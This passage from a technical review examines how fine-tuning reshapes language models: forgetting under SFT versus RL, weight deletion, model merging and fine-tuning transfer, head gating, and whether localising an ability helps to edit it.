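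Palit and colleagues then trained OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on new facts and tracked the old facts it had answered correctly. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before, but when they were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. They suggest the shared shift stays useful in the second case because a product's name hints at the kind of company that makes it, though the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

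The old facts were mostly still there in both cases. When the researchers removed the strongest direction from the change fine-tuning made to each weight matrix, most of the lost recall returned, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model forget some of the new facts, but it still remembered more of the old facts than an unedited model with equal accuracy on the new ones.

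So a loss can be partly reversible and partly permanent, and the balance changes as training continues. Large internal changes, like the activation differences in the Qwen variants that had continued pretraining, therefore don't necessarily mean that training destroyed the old components. But Palit and colleagues studied only facts, and only one ordinary pretrained model. A shared shift in scores can easily mask an association such as a fact, while a calculation with several steps may fail in other ways.

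Even methods designed to erase knowledge often leave it recoverable, as Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) point out in *Don’t Forget Your Embeddings*.

### Why RL usually forgets less than SFT

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using SFT and RL with dozens of settings for each. They tested each model on unrelated benchmarks, including common sense and coding. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models had lost much less of their earlier ability than the SFT models. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp fall in scores on the unrelated benchmarks.

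They argue that RL forgets less because it stays closer to the original model's outputs. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The value is zero if the two models give every answer $y$ the same probability, and it grows as the fine-tuned model assigns less probability to answers that the original model favoured.

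Suppose a model is asked to name an even digit, and it answers 4 in 60% of cases, 2 in 20% and 7 in 20%. RL samples the model's own answers and rewards the even ones. This removes the 7s and keeps the ratio of 4s to 2s, so the model now answers 4 in 75% of cases and 2 in 25%. SFT on examples whose answer is always 2 instead makes the model answer 2 every time. Both fine-tuned models have perfect accuracy, but the SFT model has changed much more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, RL ends at the solution with perfect accuracy that is closest to the original model.

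The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, from the new model to the old one. In the example, that divergence is 0.22 for RL and 1.61 for SFT. The mismatch matters little in practice, because both directions predicted forgetting well in a small image classifier. The direction used in the formula explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the classifier and 71% in the language models.

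How much a model forgets depends on how closely the training answers resemble the ones it would already give, not on RL itself. The small classifier forgot even less with SFT than with RL when its SFT labels were chosen to be as close as possible to its original outputs. SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model also matched RL.

For comparing components, the more important result may be that a large internal change is a poor guide to how much a model has forgotten. In the small classifier, measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34–58% of the variation in forgetting, and changes in activations explained 52–55%. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still have no mechanistic account of why a large divergence on the new task damages old abilities.

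### Does RL change fewer weights?

One possible explanation is that RL leaves most of the network's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL and found that 68.5–96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6–15% after SFT. They counted DPO and similar preference methods as RL.

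Here too, the data mattered more than the method. SFT on the model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged.

Separate RL runs also tended to change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied only the random seed, 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. In a harder test that varied the data, seed and algorithm, 59% of the weights changed by DPO also changed under another method, compared with 23% expected by chance. This looks like direct evidence that variants of one model adapt the same parts of it.

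But Shenfeld and colleagues traced the unchanged weights in their own RL runs to rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, for instance, neighbouring values are about 0.0001 apart, so a change of 0.00001 is normally rounded away. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, performance was the same, but they could now see that RL had made small changes throughout the network.

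Rounding might also explain some of the overlap between runs. Possible values are closer together for small weights, so an update that changes a small weight may be rounded away on a large one. Two runs from the same starting model could then appear to change the same weights even if their updates were unrelated. Repeating the overlap test in the more precise format, and comparing the largest changes in each run, would show how much overlap remains.

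### Which attention heads survive SFT and RL?

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for circuit-level differences between SFT and RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with each method, then searched for a circuit of attention heads in the original model and in both trained models.

For each head $h$, they learned a mask value $m_h$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the head's normal output with its output on an altered prompt, such as one with a different molecule:

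$$\tilde{a}_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}.$$

The researchers search for a small set of heads that switch the model to the altered prompt's answer when replaced. They call a head vulnerable if its mask value is clearly lower after SFT than after RL. They also count how many heads from the original circuit remain.

The original circuit has 297 heads, just over half of the model's 576. The last column of the table is the share that a random circuit of the same size would retain.

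| Model | Heads in its circuit | Original heads retained | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 265 | 52% | 46% |
| RL | 296 | 68% | 51% |

Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that SFT learns the new task faster than RL but disrupts more of the circuit. The two methods preserved similar shares of the circuit when the score on the new task was low, and the gap widened as the score rose. In the highest-scoring runs, SFT retained 63.5% of the original heads after one pass through the data and 59.0% after two, while RL retained 69.8% after one pass and 72.5% after two.

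The 52% retention after SFT is barely above the chance baseline. Taken at face value, it would mean that brief training on science questions replaced almost the whole circuit, but studies of the most important heads found no change on that scale. A search that selects half of all heads probably includes many that matter little, and those could easily change from one search to the next.

Another limitation is that the researchers found the circuit with chemistry questions, which belong to the new task. It isn't a circuit for common sense, coding or any other ability that the model might have forgotten. They report that SFT caused more forgetting of those abilities, but they give no benchmark scores and didn't test whether losing particular heads caused the forgetting.

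The comparison also depends on the order of training, which is unclear. According to the method description, RL started from the SFT model. If so, RL brought at least 48 of the original heads back into the circuit without training on any old task, which would suggest that SFT had left them intact but unused. Noisy masks could produce the same result. But the published training curves show both methods starting from the complete original circuit, which doesn't fit the method description.

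The RL model's outputs differed more from the original model's than the SFT model's did, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues take this as a sign that KL divergence may not predict forgetting reliably. But they measured KL divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. The RL model had also already been through SFT, so it isn't a fair test of whether RL alone keeps a model close to its starting point.

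### Learning a task by deleting weights

If many abilities are present but unused, a developer might be able to bring one out without giving any weight a new nonzero value. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* with Deletion Tuning, a method that sets fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

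It works on one matrix in each feed-forward block, the gate, which controls how strongly each neuron contributes. Every weight in the matrix $W$ gets a trainable number in a second matrix $G$. During training, the model uses

$$\widetilde{W} = W \odot \sigma(\alpha G),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. Training gradually raises $\alpha$, which pushes these values towards 0 or 1. At the end, the model keeps the weights whose number in $G$ is positive and deletes the rest.

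The table shows accuracy after RL on mathematics problems. The Llama models are all instruction-tuned, and they were trained and tested on GSM8K. The Qwen scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.5% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
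| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.7% | 44.4% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% |

Deletion fell a little short of full fine-tuning in the smaller models and matched it in the larger ones. It also matched SFT of all the weights in a 3B model on two sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks. The choice of weights matters, since deleting those rated least important by a standard pruning score, without training, changed accuracy on the mathematics tests by at most 2.4 points.

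Lu and colleagues measured forgetting in the three Llama models trained with RL. Average accuracy on six older tests stayed within one point of the starting level with deletion, but ended 1.3–3.1 points lower with full fine-tuning. A method that trained a random 0.05% of the weights caused more forgetting than deletion did, so changing few weights doesn't by itself explain the difference. Deletion also kept the KL divergence on the new task at or below 0.05, compared with 1.0–1.5 for full fine-tuning in the smallest and largest models. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account.

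Improving the larger models' mathematics by only deleting weights doesn't prove that they could already do it, because the choice of which weights to delete can itself carry a lot of information. The compressed list of deletions for Llama-3-8B takes up 8.4 megabytes, or about 67 million bits. A restricted form of training, whether it deletes weights or adds constant vectors as Gröger and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee that the skill was there before.

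Repeated attempts give a better estimate. Before training, Llama-3-8B solved 53% of GSM8K problems on a single random attempt, but 95.3% at least once in 128 attempts. After deletion, it solved 82% and 99.6%. The model therefore mostly became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. On the harder tests, Qwen2.5-7B went from 74% to 80% within 128 attempts, so a new ability is more plausible there.

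These figures may overstate the ability that was already present, since some correct answers in 128 attempts may be lucky results of faulty reasoning. But the remaining gap of four to six points doesn't establish a new skill, because a model might solve a problem only once in a thousand attempts, which 128 attempts could miss.

Lu and colleagues suggest comparing the weights deleted for different tasks. Comparing mathematics and code runs that start from the same base model would show whether the two kinds of training switch off the same parts of the network. However, each run begins with about 0.18% of the gate weights already marked for deletion, partly on the basis of the pruning score, so two runs could share many deletions that neither had learned.

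## Can knowing where an ability sits help to transfer or restore it?

When fine-tuning weakens an ability, another variant of the same base model often still has it. A developer could then copy weights from that variant instead of retraining. Jin and colleagues did this for science questions in nine languages and closed 28% of the gap between Qwen2.5-Math and the chat model, or 52% with some additional training. But the chat model does no better than guessing on that test, so the copying probably didn't transfer much knowledge of science.

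It is also unclear how much localisation contributed. Few studies compare the selected components with random ones, and some transfers work well when researchers move every weight change without localising anything. TruthProbe tests most directly whether a location found in one model is useful in another. It found that attention-head scores from a base model worked about as well in its variants as the variants' own scores.

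### Adding and subtracting weights

A task vector is the difference between two models' weights, usually those of a variant and its base model:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{variant}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

Model merging combines several variants into one model. The simplest method, task arithmetic, adds their task vectors to the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\tau_{\text{maths}} + \tau_{\text{code}}),$$

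where $\lambda$ sets how much of each change to keep.

This works only if the models share a base, so that each row of a weight matrix has a comparable role in all of them.

Even with a common base, task vectors can interfere. Suppose mathematics training raises a weight by 0.10 and code training lowers it by 0.08. Adding the two vectors raises the weight by only 0.02, which loses most of both changes. TIES, a merging method, first removes the smallest changes from each vector. For each remaining weight, it picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction, so here it would keep the 0.10 increase. DARE drops most changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate. If it keeps 10% of each vector, it multiplies those changes by 10, and two vectors then both change only about 1% of the weights.

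Neither method considers what a weight does, which is the information that localisation is supposed to provide.

### Copying only the selected channels

Jin and colleagues' method, ACT, uses activations to choose which weight changes to copy. In their main experiment, they copied changes from a donor, the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to a target, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They aimed to restore the target's science ability in nine languages while keeping its strength in English and Chinese mathematics.

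They first found the 1% of channels that differed most between the two models on science questions in each language. Together, the nine masks covered 4.73% of the model's weights. For each channel $i$, ACT then changes the corresponding row of weights:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i^{\text{target}} + \lambda\, m_i\,(\theta_i^{\text{donor}} - \theta_i^{\text{target}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the channel is in any of the masks and 0 otherwise.

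Suppose a row is (0.5, −0.2) in the target and (0.7, 0.1) in the donor. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the value used here, the row becomes (0.58, −0.08) if its channel is in the mask and stays the same otherwise. The vector is the difference between the two variants, so in the selected rows ACT partly undoes the mathematics training as well as adding what the chat model learned.

The last step is to fine-tune all the weights briefly, on 1,500 examples for each subject in each of 11 languages. When Jin and colleagues included this step, they first made a larger transfer, covering 11.35% of the weights with $\lambda = 0.7$.

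The table shows average accuracy for mathematics in English and Chinese and for science in the other nine languages. For comparison, the chat model scores 78.0% in mathematics and 25.5% in science.

| Transfer method | Mathematics | Science | Mathematics after fine-tuning | Science after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 12.3% | 81.2% | 16.7% |
| Task arithmetic | 87.6% | 13.4% | 84.0% | 17.1% |
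| TIES | 88.4% | 13.0% | 82.0% | 15.7% |
| DARE | 88.6% | 13.2% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| ACT | 87.4% | 16.0% | 85.0% | 19.2% |

The two original models differ by 13.2 points in science. ACT alone closes 28% of this gap, fine-tuning alone closes 33%, and the two together close 52%. In mathematics, ACT alone lowers the score by 0.8 points. Fine-tuning alone lowers it by 7.0 points, even though the fine-tuning data included mathematics, and the two together lower it by 3.2 points.

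ACT's advantage after fine-tuning varies by language. Compared with fine-tuning alone, it scores 10 points more in Telugu and 6 more in Bengali, which together account for about 70% of its average lead, but slightly less in Japanese, Thai and Vietnamese. In Swahili, ACT with fine-tuning scores 11.6%, below the 15.4% that the mathematics model scored before any restoration.

### Did the transfer restore science?

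The science questions come from GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The chat model's 25.5% is therefore no evidence that it can answer these questions in the nine languages. A lack of knowledge does not easily explain the mathematics model's 12.3%, which is about half the score expected from guessing. The model probably often fails to give an answer in a form that the test accepts.

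If so, ACT may have restored the tendency to choose an option. That would be useful, but much simpler than restoring scientific reasoning in nine languages. It would resemble cases where a model loses and regains an answer format while retaining its knowledge. Reporting how often each model gives a valid answer, and how accurate its valid answers are, would separate the two explanations. An easier science test, on which the chat model scores well above chance, would separate them even better.

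### Does the choice of channels matter?

ACT beats the other merging methods on science, but its choice of channels may not be the reason, because the methods also differ in how many weights they change and by how much. Jin and colleagues did compare ACT and DARE while changing the same share of weights, which comes close to a test against random selection. But at a share of 1%, DARE multiplies the changes it keeps by 100, which badly damages the model, while ACT doesn't rescale its changes. ACT's better result could therefore come from this difference in scaling rather than from its choice of channels.

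A fairer control would copy the same number of randomly chosen channels, from the same layers and types of matrix, with the same $\lambda$. Jin and colleagues do not report running this control. They also chose the mask size and $\lambda$ by grid search, so the control would need its own search.

None of the reported transfers tests stability, because each mask came from the same models that took part in the transfer. A direct test would be to find the channels for Arabic science by comparing the code and chat models, then use them as the mask for copying weights from the chat model into the mathematics model. If fine-tuning leaves an ability's channels in place, this mask should work nearly as well as the original mask, and both should work better than a mask of random channels. Repeating the transfer with the Arabic mathematics mask would test whether the channels are specific to science.

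The merge of three Llama 2 variants provides even less evidence about localisation. Jin and colleagues added the changes from WizardMath, Tulu-2-DPO and WizardLM to the Llama-2-13B base model.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 63.6% | 24.1% | 12.2% | 33.3% |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 34.0% | 28.1% | 32.3% | 31.5% |
| WizardLM | 55.2% | 23.4% | 36.6% | 38.4% |
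| Task arithmetic | 68.4% | 24.6% | 31.7% | 41.6% |
| TIES | 66.4% | 25.0% | 31.7% | 41.0% |
| DARE | 68.4% | 25.4% | 31.1% | 41.6% |
| ACT | 66.8% | 24.3% | 34.2% | 41.8% |

ACT's average score is 0.2 points above those of the next-best methods. Its masks contained 90% of the channels for each ability, which makes it almost the same as task arithmetic, so the similar scores are unsurprising. All four merged models also lost most of Tulu's advantage in science.

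Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, copied whole weight matrices between two small Microsoft models, Phi-3-mini and its successor Phi-3.5-mini, choosing what to copy by comparing activations. They report recovering up to 300% of the gap between the models in competition mathematics, but they tested only 50 problems. In the 300% case, the weaker model went from three correct answers to six, while the stronger one had four, and every model had to stop after 32 tokens. For each length limit, they reported the best of five transfer sizes. With a limit of 512 tokens, the best transfer added two correct answers.

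### Moving a whole update to a new version

Moving an ability doesn't always require locating it first. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took all the changes instruction tuning had made to Llama 3.0 8B and added them to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. They then did the same from 3.1 to 3.0. The table includes two mathematics tests and IFEval, which tests instruction following.

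| Model | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6% | 19.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 base with the 3.0 update | 79.8% | 29.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5% | 50.3% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6% | 17.3% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.0 base with the 3.1 update | 82.8% | 44.7% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1% | 28.8% | 76.6% |

On MATH, the score depends much more on the update than on the base model. With the 3.0 update, the newer base scores about the same as Llama 3.0 Instruct, while the 3.1 update closes most of the score gap between the older base and Llama 3.1 Instruct. Most of the gain from instruction tuning on this test can therefore transfer between the two versions without further training.

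The method also transferred language skills. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same as the fine-tuned Llama 3.0's score. The procedure did not help in Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

The two versions have to be close, though. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data. Applying the fourth checkpoint's fine-tuning update to the fifth raised GSM8K accuracy from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly higher than fine-tuning the fifth directly. Applying the first checkpoint's update to the fourth lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 27.5%. The neurons were in the same order in both checkpoints because they came from one pretraining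 run, but the later training had evidently changed the weights too much for the earlier update to work.

The researchers conclude that transfer works best between models that are linearly connected, meaning that a model whose weights are partway between theirs still performs well. The receiving model also has to be capable enough. The third checkpoint's update improved the fourth, but the fourth checkpoint's update slightly harmed the third.

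These results help explain why plain merging did well in Llama 2 and poorly in Qwen. The Llama 2 variants are close to their base, while Qwen2.5-Math has had far more additional training. Jin and colleagues give the same explanation and add that the two Qwen models have different configurations. If localisation helps with transfer, it is probably most useful between distant variants like the Qwen models, where copying everything does damage. A control with random channels would also be most informative there.

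Other methods try to make transfer possible in more cases. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) adapts a task vector to a new version of a model without retraining or additional data. Chen, Zhou and colleagues, in *Extracting and Combining Abilities For Building Multi-lingual Ability-enhanced Large Language Models*, try to separate the weights for an ability from those for a language, so that adding and subtracting them can give a model the ability in a new language.

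### Using the base model's head scores in its variants

TruthProbe comes closer to testing stability because it applies a location found in one model to another. It uses the Truth Scores that Choi and colleagues measured for a base model's attention heads to strengthen or weaken the same heads in a variant, without changing any weights.

It multiplies the output of each head $h$ in layer $l$ by a gate:

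$$g_l^h = 1 + \lambda \cdot \text{norm}(S_l^h),$$

where $S_l^h$ is the head's Truth Score. In some tests, the normalisation subtracts the average score of the layer. If that average is 0.60 and $\lambda$ is 4.5, a head with a score of 0.70 gets a gate of 1.45 and a head with a score of 0.55 gets one of about 0.78.

Choi and colleagues compared gates based on the language model's scores with gates based on each image-reading variant's own scores. POPE consists of questions about whether an object is in a picture. For the caption test, they counted how many of 500 captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, so a lower count is better.

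| Variant | POPE, no gates | POPE, base scores | POPE, own scores | False captions, no gates | False captions, base scores | False captions, own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.9% | 86.7% | 86.8% | 23.0% | 17.4% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 87.7% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 13.4% | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.6% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 13.2% | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.1% | 87.3% | 87.1% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 11.0% |

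On POPE, the two sets of scores give almost identical results, as we would expect if the heads keep their roles. Using the base model's scores also saves computation, because probing LLaVA-NeXT takes about 22 times as much as probing its base model, Vicuna-7B. But the gains are small in three of the four models, so the results have little room to differ.

The caption results vary more, partly because Choi and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ separately for each case. In LLaVA-1.5, the base scores did better, with a $\lambda$ of 7.5 compared with 4.5 for the model's own scores. In Qwen2.5-VL, the values were reversed and the model's own scores did better. The strength of the gates may therefore matter more than where the scores came from. The figure for Qwen2.5-VL with base scores is also uncertain, since a second table in the paper gives 13.2% false captions with the gates and 13.0% without them.

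Random gates made both LLaVA models worse on POPE, but they ranged from 0 to 2, while TruthProbe's gates on that test ranged from 1 to at most 1.3. Random gates could do more harm simply because they change the heads much more. A control that shuffled the real scores among the heads of each layer would keep the size of the changes the same.

The largest improvement in a text model is even harder to interpret. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises hallucinated answers, Vicuna's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 48.5% with gates based on scores from its base model, Llama 2, but fell slightly to 38.5% with gates based on its own scores. The correct answers appear to be split evenly between two verdicts, so 48.5% is still no better than guessing. The published precision and recall imply that Vicuna gave one of the verdicts about 21% of the time without gates and 70% of the time with them.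 The gates changed which verdict it gave more often, but there is no sign that they made it better at telling true answers from false ones.

The result for LLaVA-Med, a medical variant, was more encouraging. Using scores from its base language model raised the variant's accuracy on 500 questions about chest scans from 48.8% to 55.0%, although the probe used only general text. Choi and colleagues didn't compare this with the result of using the variant's own scores.

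Another useful control would be to gate LLaVA with scores from the unrelated Mistral-7B, which has the same number of layers and heads. Mistral's scores barely correlate with Vicuna's, so they shouldn't help. If they did, the benefit would come from something other than inherited heads, such as amplifying the later layers.

### Choosing which layers to train or freeze

Knowing where an ability sits can also guide training. Wang and colleagues, who tracked arithmetic circuits through fine-tuning, used their findings to improve LoRA. They compared each circuit before and after an initial round of fine-tuning and identified the five layers whose connections had changed most. They then went back to the original model and fine-tuned it with a LoRA rank of 32 in those layers and 8 in the others. A higher rank allows more complex changes to a layer's weights.

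The table compares this method, CircuitLoRA, with ordinary LoRA and with a variant that gives the higher rank to five random layers. Each score is the average of five runs.

| Task | LoRA, rank 16 | Random layers | CircuitLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 78.4% | 77.5% | 82.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Number sequences | 83.4% | 81.7% | 92.2% |
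| Least common multiple | 91.2% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Linear functions | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% |

CircuitLoRA trains slightly fewer parameters than rank-16 LoRA. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.46% over ordinary LoRA of similar size. The comparison with random layers is more important because those runs train exactly as many parameters as CircuitLoRA. CircuitLoRA beats them by an average of 4.0 points in this setting and 2.0 points when all the ranks are higher.

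This is good evidence that the choice of layers matters, and ACT lacks such evidence. But choosing the layers may not require a circuit. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, so giving the higher rank to five middle layers might work just as well. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it requires fine-tuning the model once to find out where to fine-tune it.

Wang and colleagues partly avoided that difficulty. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, they chose the layers by combining the circuits for addition and subtraction with those for multiplication and division. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 67.2% when they used the circuit for the two-step task itself and 62.3% with random layers. So locations found for simpler tasks helped somewhat with a harder one, at least within the same model.

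Freezing is the opposite approach, in which the developer locates the weights that an existing ability needs and prevents training from changing them. Wan and Zhao (2026), in *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models via Selective Parameter Optimization*, score each weight $w_i$ by how sensitive the model's loss $\ell$ is to it on general text:

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}\right|\right].$$

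One method scores each weight by its importance to language in general, freezes every weight that scores above a threshold, and trains the rest on the new subject. It reportedly reduced forgetting in GPT-J and Llama 3 after training on science, medical and physical reasoning questions. Because the scores aren't specific to any ability, the method isn't designed to protect a single one, such as arithmetic.

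*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) describes CoFiTune, which searches for the modules that the new task needs and freezes the others. CoFiTune also limits how far training can change the weights in the chosen modules.

Freezing the components behind an ability doesn't guarantee that the ability will survive, because training can still change the inputs those components receive or make later layers override their output. A developer who wanted to protect arithmetic would have to test it during training, even with every weight in the arithmetic circuit frozen.

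### Does finding an ability show where to edit it?

All these methods assume that where researchers find an ability is a good place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

The researchers located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. Separately, they used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a false answer.

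Knowing where tracing found a fact barely helped to predict how well an edit would work in a given layer. In layer 6, the one ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

One reason is that ROME could override facts with average success above 96% in every layer tested except the last. An edit only has to add a strong enough signal for the new answer before the output, so it can succeed without changing the place where the model stores the old one.

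Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthful heads, using the kind of probe TruthProbe relies on. In Alpaca-7B, a variant of Llama-7B, they selected the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Shifting those outputs towards the average for true answers improved the model's answers much more than doing the same to random heads.

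They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, and the advantage disappeared. Edits to 16 random heads were often as good as edits to the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the whole model for truthfulness. When they edited single heads, five of 24 chosen at random each worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had a high probe score.

A successful transfer or edit is therefore weak evidence that the selected components hold the ability, especially when the method includes training. This is a particular concern for ACT's best result, because the fine-tuning after the transfer can adjust every weight. The objection is weaker for simple interventions. Location did matter in Wang and Veitch's first experiment, which used a simple shift, and TruthProbe's gates are closer to that shift than to a trained edit.

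*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports that location matters more when an edit has to last than when it only has to change an answer. The researchers removed or replaced facts by training only the components that look them up. These edits carried over better to differently worded questions, had fewer side effects and were harder to reverse by retraining than edits guided by other localisation methods. Those methods mainly look for components that preserve the model's output, so they may identify components that pass a fact along instead of those that retrieve it.

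Findings about localising facts may also not apply to abilities. In *Capability Localization*, Huang et al. could not reliably localise individual facts, but they found neurons associated with broader capabilities and report that these neurons can improve performance across datasets. If that holds more generally, localisation could still work for mathematics or code even though causal tracing failed to guide edits to single facts. Researchers could test this by transferring an ability through selected channels and through random ones, then comparing how well each version handles new kinds of questions and survives further fine-tuning.
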